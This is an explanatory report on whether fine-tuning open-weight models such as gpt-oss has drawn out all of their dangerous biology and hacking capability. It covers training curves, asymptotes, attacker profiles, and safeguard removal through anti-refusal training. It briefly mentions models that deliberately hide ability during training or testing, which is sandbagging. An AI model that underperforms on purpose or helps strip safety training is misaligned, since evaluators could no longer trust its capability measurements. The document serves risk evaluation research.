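# Judging whether fine-tuning has brought out all of a model's dangerous capability

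## What it means to say that elicitation is saturated

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are public, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Before releasing such a model, a developer may want to know how much it could help someone who is planning a biological attack or breaking into computer networks. One way to find out is to retrain the model for biology or hacking, as an attacker would, and test how capable it becomes. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 and called the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

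Elicitation is work to make a model show the most it can do on a task, whether by training, prompting, tools or repeated attempts. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that the purpose is to avoid underestimating what models can do. Elicitation is saturated when further effort within the attacker's budget would not raise performance by an amount that matters. A developer who can show this has a fair idea of how capable the model could become in an attacker's hands, rather than knowing only how far one team got in the time it had.

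### Why the released model is a poor guide to the risk

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a developer loses all of these controls when it publishes the weights, and it cannot take the weights back. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, mostly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on open weights as relatively easy to remove, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), bad actors can disable them by retraining the model on harmful examples.

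Developers of earlier open-weight models reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts, and offered that as an estimate of possible harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the OpenAI paper that introduced malicious fine-tuning, object that such tests study the released version of the model, which an attacker has no reason to keep. The error can be large. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. The retrained version scored above the human experts.

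### Ways of getting more out of a model

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on worked examples, making it more likely to produce text like them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or program grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader has to be able to recognise a right answer, but nobody has to write one out. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is often supervised fine-tuning with examples supplied by the other model.

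A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. It can greatly improve what the model can do without changing its parameters. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo on a test of exploiting one common type of software flaw. In the first published results, the model exploited 5% of the flaws. A later project put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

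*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways an attacker can improve a hacking agent without outside help: try the task more often, allow more steps in each try, rewrite the prompt after a failure, train the model on its own successes, and redesign the scaffold's workflow. A recipe is one full choice of algorithm, data, settings, tools and task environment, and these can be combined into far more recipes than any team could run.

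To score a recipe fairly, the team needs a held-out test, a set of tasks not used in training. Otherwise a high score may only show that the model has memorised the answers. Wallace and colleagues trained on puzzles from hacking competitions at high-school and college level, plus some of unrated difficulty. They used a second collection to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final score. Since the model had a web browser, they also blocked the sites where people post solutions.

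### Four quantities

Suppose a developer has a held-out test of 100 hacking tasks and has decided that a model that can solve 70 of them is too dangerous to release. The developer retrains its model as an attacker might. The scores below are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | What the retrained model solved on the day | 52 |
| Asymptote of the recipe | What the same recipe would approach with unlimited computation | 55 |
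| Attacker's ceiling | The best a specified attacker could reach with a stated budget, skill, data and time | 63 |
| Best by any method | The most that anyone could ever get out of this model, including by techniques nobody has invented yet | 85 |

The developer has observed only the 52. They might get the 55 by extrapolating the training curve, which has nearly stopped rising, to its limit. But that limit depends on the training recipe. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares two training runs, one of which gains quickly but settles at a lower level than the slower one, so different choices could have led to a different limit. Even for a single recipe, the limit is inferred. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits two curves to the same training results, one with an upper limit and one without, and both match the observed range well.

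The attacker in the example reaches 63, perhaps with a better scaffold and a dataset that the developer did not have. Reaching 85 would take methods and resources that this attacker does not have.

In this example, the first number in the table is always the lowest of the four, but that need not be true in general. Suppose a poorer attacker cannot afford the developer's recipe and can reach at most 40. The developer's 52 is then above anything this attacker could achieve. For a measurement to be an upper bound on risk, the tester has to elicit more capability than the attacker can.

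Unless elicitation is saturated, a measurement is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model solves a task fairly, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the skill or the testers may have elicited it poorly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation was optimal. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats this point as commonplace and adds that a report that a model lacks an ability deserves no more trust than the testers' efforts to elicit that ability.

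A release decision requires an upper bound. The developer wants to know that the attacker will stay under 70, but a measured score of 52 is equally consistent with a tolerable ceiling of 63 and a ceiling of 74.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception to their argument for misuse by people, where they say evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit, not the system's full potential. The developer then has the smaller task of eliciting about as much as an attacker could, or more. They doubt that current testing manages even this, and open weights make it harder. Testers usually have an advantage over attackers because they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, but publishing the weights gives attackers both options. The developer of an open-weight model still has some private advantages, such as unpublished training methods and stronger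 in-house models, but whether these are enough depends on the attacker.

### Naming the attacker

The claim that elicitation is saturated has no definite meaning until we specify whose effort it refers to. For the same model with the same measured score of 52, the claim could be true for a student with one graphics card, doubtful for a criminal group with a million dollars, and false for a government laboratory. Zhang generalizes this, arguing that nobody can reliably interpret an evaluation result that does not specify the actor behind it.

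In the paper by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI specified an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (RL), knowledge of machine learning, the ability to collect data in the harmful domain, and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This adversary can do substantial further training on a finished model, but has neither the expertise nor the compute to build a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. To simulate the adversary, OpenAI used its most effective internal RL techniques.

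That is a strong attacker by the standards of the field, but it is easy to name a stronger one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, noted in a footnote that nobody had asked it to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI's definition allowed. Its example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

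The start-up in this example need not mean any harm. Wallace and colleagues observe that dangerous skill could arise as a by-product of training for ordinary science or security work. Someone who wanted to misuse the start-up's model would then only have to download it, and would need no training infrastructure. So a statement about the first attacker's ceiling can be correct and still miss a way for a weaker attacker to get a stronger model.

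Other researchers have chosen different attackers. Wei and colleagues gave theirs 8 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and no outside help. Even so, performance on one set of high-school hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, assumes low-budget supervised fine-tuning. It excludes attempts to remove or retrain the model's protected component, on the grounds that they cost much more. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the attacker controls everything about the later training, including the data, the objective and the number of updates. A defence that holds against the low-budget attacker could fail against one who controls all the later training, and a developer could learn little from either result about OpenAI's attacker, who has a seven-figure budget.

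To sort this out, Zhang proposes a form with six entries: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five graded levels. Large-scale malicious fine-tuning of the OpenAI kind falls in the band from $1 million to $10 million, and the band above it covers states and near-states. For OpenAI's attacker, the entries for skill and money are clear enough, but there is nothing to enter for time or for how many people are working together.

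Time may be the more serious omission. Barnett and Thiergart note that benchmark scores often improve steadily and significantly while the underlying model stays the same. Published weights remain available, so a patient attacker can use techniques that others discover later. The ceiling for the first five years after release is therefore different from the ceiling for the first six months.

Most developers describe the attacker less precisely than OpenAI did. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found descriptions that ranged from precise to absent. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, specifies a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Others say only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published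 no such policies. Without a defined attacker, a tester cannot say whether 5 or 100 attempts per task is the right number.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for their leading models and found no mention of it for five of the models, including the open-weight Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6.

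### Saturated benchmarks, removed refusals and safe models

Elicitation is saturated when an attacker would gain little or nothing more by trying harder. This can happen at any score, 52 or 3, with plenty of tasks on the test still unsolved. A *benchmark*, by contrast, is saturated when models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them, as with GPT-4 Turbo's eventual 100% on the software flaws.

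Removing refusals achieves much less than saturating elicitation, because it uncovers skill the model already had, while a claim of saturation also has to cover skill that further training could add. Wallace and colleagues separate anti-refusal training, which makes the model comply with dangerous requests, from training that raises its skill in a particular domain. Anti-refusal training produces a helpful-only model, one trained not to refuse. They used it to bring refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while keeping the model's scores on general benchmarks. The attacker in *A Few Steps Further* wants only compliance with harmful requests and no loss of general ability.

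Saturation also does not make a model safe. If the developer in the invented example had measured 80 and shown that no attacker could do better, elicitation would be saturated and the model would be over the line. Even for a model below the line, a capability score leaves out other matters, such as which attacks are plausible and what other models already offer. Wallace and colleagues say that their paper does not make a final determination of the risk, and METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. The OpenAI paper acknowledges that comparison with existing models can mislead, because a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, can bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single step looking large.

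### The argument in numbered premises

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets one out for hacking, including a claim that testers elicited the model's capabilities as fully as the risk model requires. This ties the standard to an attacker rather than to the best result any method could achieve. For an open-weight release, once the developer has specified the attacker, the argument can run as follows.

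1. The developer ran its recipe to its limit, so more of the same training would add nothing that matters.
2. Other methods, including other kinds of training, better scaffolds and more attempts, would add nothing that matters.
3. Other teams, with ideas and data that the developer lacks, would add nothing that matters within the attacker's budget.
4. The tests measure the skills on which the feared harm depends.
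5. The gap between the measured score and the danger threshold is larger than the remaining error.

If all five premises hold, the specified attacker cannot bring the model to the threshold. The first premise covers the gap between the measured score and the recipe's asymptote. The second and third cover the gap between that asymptote and the highest score the attacker could reach. These three premises together make up the claim that elicitation is saturated, and the last two connect that claim to a decision.

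Strictly read, the first three are almost certainly false, because somebody can nearly always find another point or two. What the developer needs is for the shortfalls to be small when added up:

measured score + missed by the recipe + missed by other methods + missed by other teams + measurement error < threshold

In the invented case, more computation would have solved 3 tasks that the recipe left unsolved. If other methods would solve 5 more and other teams another 3, that accounts for the attacker's 63. Adding 4 for uncertainty in the score gives 67, which is under the threshold of 70, so the model passes even though its elicitation fell 11 tasks short. With a threshold of 65, it would fail on the same evidence. The safety case template makes use of this when it suggests setting thresholds conservatively, so that some extra performance in the real world would not yet be dangerous.

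Calculating how far a model is from a capability threshold requires a numerical threshold, which is often missing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, defines its High threshold only in words, as the level at which a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. METR noted that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches that level. Outsiders can therefore see the measured scores but can't calculate how far they are from the threshold.

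The calculation leaves out premise 4. Most of OpenAI's tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps that would hold an attacker back, and its training puzzles included no real, previously unknown software flaws. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that an evaluation can certify only what the evaluator can distinguish, and that stronger elicitation does not change this. If the harm depends on a skill the tests don't measure, a margin of 18 tasks does not protect against it.

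## Why a flat training curve does not settle the question

A developer who fine-tunes a model for biology or hacking usually tests it at intervals and plots the scores, which tend to climb steeply and then level off. Sometimes this plateau is the most the model can do. But scores can also stop rising, or seem to, because of the training method or tasks, the test, or the scale of the graph, and an attacker might then still draw out more capability.

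### Slow gains on a linear axis

Recent work on RL often describes these curves with a sigmoid, a function that rises towards a limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta and several universities, uses this version:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the score after computation C, R0 is the score before training, and A is the asymptote. Cmid is the computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Computation is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

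Take an invented run with R0 = 20, A = 60, Cmid = 1,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. The first 1,000 hours lift the score from 20 to 40. After 8,000 hours it is 55.6, and after 9,000 it is 56.0. On a graph with an ordinary linear axis, a gain of 0.4 points in 1,000 hours looks flat, yet 4 points are still to come. Rearranging the formula gives the distance left to go:

A − R(C) = (A − R0) / (1 + (C/Cmid)^B)

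That gap is 4 points at 9,000 hours, 2 points at 19,000 and 1 point at 39,000, so each halving takes about twice the computation. A logarithmic axis, on which every doubling of computation takes up the same width, makes the remaining rise visible. The score rises by 3.6 points between 4,000 and 8,000 hours and by another 2.1 between 8,000 and 16,000.

Even a curve with no limit will look flat on a linear axis. Suppose every doubling of computation adds 5 points, a pattern called log-linear. Going from 8,000 to 9,000 hours then adds less than 1 point, and the graph again seems to have levelled off. Meta reported log-linear growth in the training scores of its Muse Spark model in April 2026, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

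Noise also hides slow gains. If a model tries each of 100 tasks once and scores about 56, the standard error is about 5 points, more than ten times the gain between 8,000 and 9,000 hours. The Meta-led team tested its models on 1,000 held-out maths problems with 16 attempts at each, which reduces the standard error to 0.4 points or less. Even that is too large to establish a 0.4-point gain from two neighbouring tests, so the team fitted a curve through many test results.

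### An asymptote belongs to a recipe

The same team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Its longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a sigmoid fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. Three runs of one recipe gave such similar asymptotes that the team adopted an error margin of 0.02, on a scale where 1 means solving every problem. So if a recipe is stable, a developer can learn quite a lot about the limit before reaching it.

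However, changing the training recipe often moved the limit. In one early version, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. In the final version, a larger batch (more attempts behind each update of the model) raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. The larger batch was also much slower, reaching the half-way point after 10,909 GPU-hours rather than 2,542. Anyone comparing the two early on would probably have dropped the larger batch, despite its higher limit.

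A second recipe in the invented example, with an asymptote of 75 and a halfway point of 4,000 hours, shows how this could mislead a developer.

| GPU-hours | Recipe with A = 60 | Recipe with A = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 31.0 |
| 4,000 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
| 8,000 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| 16,000 | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| 32,000 | 58.8 | 68.9 |

A team that tried both for 4,000 hours would choose the first, run it until it flattened and report a score in the high fifties. Measuring that curve more carefully would not reveal how well the second recipe does with more training. If the danger threshold is 70, the second recipe reaches it after 40,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that costs $120,000, which OpenAI's attacker could afford with a seven-figure budget.

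Some of the evidence favors developers. When the Meta-led team took its finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, most versions ended within 0.02 of the same asymptote and differed mainly in speed. Once a recipe is good, many of its remaining choices may matter little to the final score. A company with a mature training system has probably fixed the kind of numerical fault that lowered the final score by 0.09. But these results come from mathematics, where a program can check every answer, and they do not show how far recipes differ in biology or hacking.

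### Stalls that turned out to be temporary

A training run can also stall for reasons its operators could fix. Many runs gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model's parameters. By the end, the changes are so small that the score levels off, even if the model could still learn more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes an early plateau to this. When the researchers restarted from the plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy began to rise again. However, much of the improvement came from putting answers into the required format, and reasoning improved only modestly.

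Other runs break down. In the Meta-led study, the starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's answers were being cut off at the length limit. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports extended runs in which progress stalled or scores on programming problems fell sharply. Training of this kind penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The researchers did a hard reset, replacing that copy with a newer one and clearing the optimiser's stored state, and training became effective again.

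In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) ran the most direct test of a plateau. They continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stalled after 3,000 steps of RL, once with the old setting of 16 attempts at each problem per update and once with 512. Both runs used 64 H100 processors.

| Training after the stall | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
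| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

More training with the old recipe added less than a point on each of the three sets. The new recipe scored higher on all three after fewer hours of training, and its scores were still rising when the run ended. Liu and colleagues conclude that such plateaus come from too little exploration and are not fundamental limits.

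The extra gains were small, however, at 1.3 to 2.2 points over the stalled model. With equal computation, the new recipe led by about a third of a percentage point across more than 10,000 test problems. That difference was statistically clear, but it would matter to a release decision only if the model were already very close to the threshold. On a few benchmarks, neither setting brought consistent gains. The experiment shows that a plateau can be false, though in this case the new recipe added only about two points. The gain might be larger or smaller for a larger model learning a less familiar subject.

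### Tasks that give training nothing to work with

In the common forms of RL used here, the model tries each task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens when every attempt succeeds.

Suppose a model solves a hard task once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, while a group of 512 has a 40% chance. With groups of 16, training will almost never have a success to reinforce, so the score on tasks like this will stay at zero even though the model can occasionally solve them. In the Nvidia experiment, 41% of attempts were usable for training with groups of 16, compared with 62% with groups of 512. The rest came from problems where every attempt in the group succeeded or every attempt failed.

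A curve that stays flat at zero is especially weak evidence that fine-tuning has brought out all of a model's capability. On OpenAI's simulated computer networks, for example, every model scored 0% without hints. An attacker who broke such a task into easier stages, or had a few worked solutions, might be able to make progress in training where the developer made none. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, also raise the possibility that a model could hold back during training, which would keep the curve low despite the model's ability.

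A model can also use up its training data. Once it reliably solves the tasks within its reach, only tasks it can't solve are left, and the curve flattens. Wallace and colleagues had 264 puzzles for their hacking run, and they acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. An attacker with more or different puzzles would be using a different training recipe with its own limit.

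*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* illustrates how much the choice of data can matter. It describes training one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. After 200 steps, the first copy scored 33% on a 2024 mathematics competition and the second scored 46%. The curves fitted to their scores levelled off at 36% and 47%. A team with only the maths problems would have seen its curve flatten towards 36% and had no reason to suspect that adding coding problems would raise the maths score by more than ten points.

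RL may also be the wrong way to supply some of what a dangerous capability requires. Wallace and colleagues point out that many harmful capabilities depend on knowledge as much as on reasoning. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and they say that restoring those documents might achieve more than further RL. They looked for signs of an easy gain from more biology data by testing OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology-related text in its pretraining data. After the same anti-refusal training, it did no better than expected on biology tests. This is mildly reassuring, but o4-mini is a different model, and they did not test gpt-oss with the missing documents restored.

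### The test and the stopping rule

Sometimes the model is still improving but the test cannot measure it. If the marking key has the wrong answer for 8 of 100 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 92, and a curve that flattens at 91 only means that the model has nearly reached the highest score the test allows. Harder questions might show that it is still improving.

Averaging several tests can hide improvement in one skill, because training may damage another at the same time. The Qwen model trained only on maths gained 12 points on one maths benchmark and lost 8 on a test of using tools, so the average of the two scores would rise by only about 2 points. A nearly flat average is therefore poor evidence that a particular dangerous skill has stopped improving.

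Early stopping can also make a training curve end flat. The developer tracks the score on a validation set, such as the public puzzle collection Cybench that Wallace and colleagues set aside for this purpose, and ends the run or returns to an earlier checkpoint when that score stops improving. This is a sensible precaution against a model merely memorising its training puzzles, but it prevents the developer from seeing whether the score would have risen again with more training, as it sometimes did after the stalls described above.

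Chance can also trigger the stop. With 40 puzzles in a validation set, a single puzzle moves the score by 2.5 points, enough to hide many hours of slow progress. The validation set may also fail to track the skill that matters. In the Meta-led study, scores from small-batch runs stalled early on separate benchmarks but kept rising on held-out problems from the training collection. A developer watching the benchmarks would have stopped sooner than one watching the held-out problems, and neither set would necessarily have tracked the skill an attacker needs.

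### The published biology curve for gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues published a curve from their biology run that plots the model's score on Gryphon Free Response against the number of training steps, with the steps on a linear axis. The released gpt-oss refused to answer these long-form questions. As the refusals disappear, the score rises above that of the human experts.

The curve is good evidence that malicious fine-tuning worked, but it does not settle whether the run had reached its limit. On a linear axis, a flat stretch at the end would look much the same whether the score was 1 point or 5 points below its asymptote.

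Refusals make the curve harder to read. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model answers 5% of the questions at the start and all of them at the end, while its average mark on the questions it answers rises from 30 to 34. The published score would rise from 1.5 to 34. Only 4 points of that rise would come from greater skill, and they would be hard to see on the graph beside the much larger jump from refusing to answering. To judge the attacker's ceiling, the developer needs to see those 4 points and any that might follow. Wallace and colleagues say that the improvements in biology came partly from the end of refusals and partly from increased capability. They also tested a version of gpt-oss with only the anti-refusal training, and a curve starting from that version would have shown the growth in skill more clearly.

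OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive RL and used the same training system for malicious fine-tuning, so, according to the paper, it expected targeted improvements and no dramatic shift in general ability. That expectation was reasonable, but it also means that an early plateau would have been unsurprising whether or not other recipes could do better. Similarly, the stalled Nvidia model gained only a third of a point in maths from 535 more steps of the old training. The curve also covers only one test, which uses free-response questions. The model still scored below the experts on other biology tests, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, and the curve doesn't show whether those scores had stopped rising.

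### What a useful curve would report

A more informative curve would show computation on a logarithmic axis and cover several doublings, so that readers could see whether each doubling still brings a gain. It would measure performance on tasks held out of training and report the number of tasks and attempts behind each point. The developer would also repeat the run with several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in training, to check whether a run had stalled through bad luck.

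The developer would also estimate the asymptote, the score at which the curve levels off, and report an interval around it. Repeated runs account for the part of that interval due to chance, but the choice of formula can affect the estimate far more. When the Meta-led team fitted a power law, another common curve, to its 100,000-hour run using data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the predicted asymptote was 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours changed the prediction to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases, and the actual scores levelled off near 0.65.

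The sigmoid is not always so dependable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fits it to the programming scores of the Qwen model trained only on maths, which had risen from 29% to 35%. The fitted asymptote is 100%, the highest value the method allows, and the half-way point is beyond a million GPU-hours. These figures are not a usable forecast, because the scores curved too little to locate a limit and a proper uncertainty interval would have been very wide.

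A developer can check the fit by holding back the later part of the run and trying to predict it. In that paper, Berkeley researchers fitted both a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to the first 200 steps, then trained on to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The performance of the model trained on maths and code curved towards a limit, as the sigmoid predicted. The performance of the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear curve, which has no limit. Predictions were more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning, which suggests that hacking scores may also be hard to forecast.

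Suppose the developer in the invented example did all this and reported a measured score of 56 and an asymptote of 60, with an interval from 57 to 65. The measured score would be about 4 points below what the recipe could reach, or 9 points below if we cautiously use the top of the interval. With the threshold at 70, the cautious figure leaves a margin of 5 points for other methods, other teams and measurement error. The slower recipe in the table would still cross the threshold, because its asymptote is 75.

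## Agreement between supervised, reinforcement and distillation training

If a model's scores have leveled off under one training method, a developer can train the same model again with another method and check whether it scores higher. Suppose the model completes 56 of 100 tasks after reinforcement learning (RL) and 55 after supervised fine-tuning. The developer can then argue that two such different methods are unlikely to level off at nearly the same score by chance, so the limit probably lies in the model.

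The argument depends on the methods failing for different reasons, and to some extent they do. RL makes no progress on a task the model never solves. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the examples contain the solution, but somebody has to supply them, and the training works badly if they are wrong, scarce or hard for the model to imitate. Distillation gets examples easily from a stronger model, but it depends on what that model can do.

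If the methods produce different scores, the lower score was not the most the model could do. Similar scores are harder to interpret, because the methods may have reached the model's limit or may all have fallen short of it for a shared reason, such as a training set that left out an important skill.

### OpenAI's comparison on hacking challenges

OpenAI tried several methods of raising gpt-oss's hacking ability. The main one was RL on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system or a file to find a hidden string of text. The model had a terminal with security tools and a web browser. Wallace and colleagues saw a slight improvement on the professional-level challenges held out for the final test, but the new score was within the old one's confidence interval.

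The paper gives some reasons why RL achieved so little. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help. The browser also made little difference, because the trained model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Finally, gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and work through long tasks.

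For the supervised method, they ran an internal model, a precursor of OpenAI's o3, on the high-school and unrated challenges, kept only its successful solutions, and trained gpt-oss on them. Since the examples came from another model, this was also distillation, so the comparison is between only two kinds of training. Neither this version nor a variant with reworded solutions improved the score.

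In the variant, gpt-oss reworded each message of the solutions before training on them. A model trained on another model's text has to learn an unfamiliar style along with the skill, and the change of style can hurt its performance. Training on the reworded solutions also failed, so the difference in style is less likely to explain the result. The examples may still have been too few or too easy, or gpt-oss may have had little left to gain.

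Wallace and colleagues also tried two ways of using more computation at test time. They report that none of the added methods, including supervised training, gained more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss level with o3. Even a four-point gain could matter close to a threshold. The developer in the invented example had only five points of margin left for other methods, other teams and measurement error. Some of the confidence intervals are also several points wide, especially in hacking, so a real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

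All the runs began from gpt-oss, the model in question, but they also shared a pool of challenges, basic tools and a team. The pool covered cryptography well and other areas unevenly. If gpt-oss needed practice in something the pool did not contain, neither RL nor supervised training would have provided it.

The methods also did not get equal effort. Wallace and colleagues say that they looked into supervised training only briefly and concentrated on RL. If the brief attempt had beaten RL, it would have proved that RL had missed something. Its failure is much less informative, because a longer attempt might have gone better.

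Both methods also left the model close to where it started, which could mean that the model had reached its limit or that neither method worked. To tell these apart, the developer needs a control, a model with known room for improvement on which the same training does succeed. OpenAI's RL system had a long record of improving models, but Wallace and colleagues describe no control for the supervised run on hacking solutions.

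### The cost of a shared flaw

Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of falling materially short of the attacker's ceiling. The developer uses the highest of the three scores, so the estimate is too low only if all three methods fall short. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a flaw that makes all three methods miss, such as a gap in the training challenges. Each method still misses 30% of the time overall. When the flaw is absent, which is 80% of the time, each method must therefore miss with some smaller probability q:

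0.2 + 0.8q = 0.3, so q = 0.125

The chance that all three miss is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

No method has become worse, but the chance that all three miss has risen from 2.7% to about 20%. Adding more methods with the same flaw would not bring it below 20%.

The developer can also use the agreement between the three scores to work out how likely it is that the agreed level is too low. The table is based on the simple assumption that if all three methods fall short of the model's full capability, they stop at the same level.

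| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All three reach the ceiling | 34.3% | 53.6% |
| All three miss it | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Chance that the agreed level is too low | 7.3% | 27.3% |

The last row is the chance that all three methods miss the ceiling divided by the chance that all three agree, whether they are right or wrong. With one method, the developer had a 30% chance of missing the ceiling. If three independent methods agree, the chance falls to about 7%, and probably lower, because methods that fail for unrelated reasons would usually stop at different levels. With the shared flaw, it falls only to 27%.

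These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured how often OpenAI's methods would fail together. Still, the calculation shows where extra effort helps most. Rerunning RL with another random seed addresses bad luck in that run, which the 20% doesn't include. Building a new set of challenges independently of the old one could reduce the 20%.

### Biology had no comparable check

Wallace and colleagues thought it especially important to test biology because OpenAI was already treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High capability in that field. But they relied mainly on reinforcement learning for biology, and they report no supervised or distilled version for comparison.

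A second training method might have been more useful in biology than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals, so training on worked examples might have added skill that RL did not.

In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest below human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so the team had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. The model still did not reach the expert level. It may have reached the limit of its ability, or the errors o3 invented may have been poor practice for the test. Supervised training on experts' own corrections might have shown which explanation was right.

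OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini instead of using a second method. o4-mini was trained on about twice as much biology text but did about as well at biology. The two models also match on general science and mathematics tests, so training on less biology text does not seem to have limited gpt-oss's performance in biology. Wallace and colleagues cautiously suggest that an attacker might get no quick gains from adding more of it.

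This is useful evidence because a twofold difference in training text is large. However, GPQA, one of the general tests, includes biology questions, so choosing models with similar GPQA scores could hide part of a difference in biology ability.

A bigger problem is that an attacker could look for the kind of hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out, instead of adding biology text at random. The model might learn more from a small, well-chosen collection than from twice as much general biology text.

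### Recovering an ability that the model is hiding

Nobody knows gpt-oss's maximum capability, so nobody can check whether OpenAI's methods reached it. Researchers can run this check on a model with a known ability by training it to hide that ability, then measuring how much of it further training brings back.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested elicitation methods on models that performed well when a password appeared in the prompt and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The methods had to recover the stronger performance without the password, and the score with the password measured how much there was to recover.

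Supervised training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as computer programs or worked maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

Supervised training and RL gave different results on two of the tasks. When the model had to explain the mistake in a faulty program, supervised training fell well short of the password score, even with many examples. RL recovered most of the performance, provided that the locked model started from a good enough level. On maths problems, supervised training came close to the password score, but RL did badly because the locked model was imitating a model that was very poor at maths, so it rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce. On either task, a developer who used only the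 less effective method would have underestimated the model's capability, and running both would have revealed the error.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that combining RL with some supervised training on examples of middling quality often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone. OpenAI's four-point figure seems to describe each added method separately. If so, it does not cover an attacker who trains the model on examples and then continues with RL.

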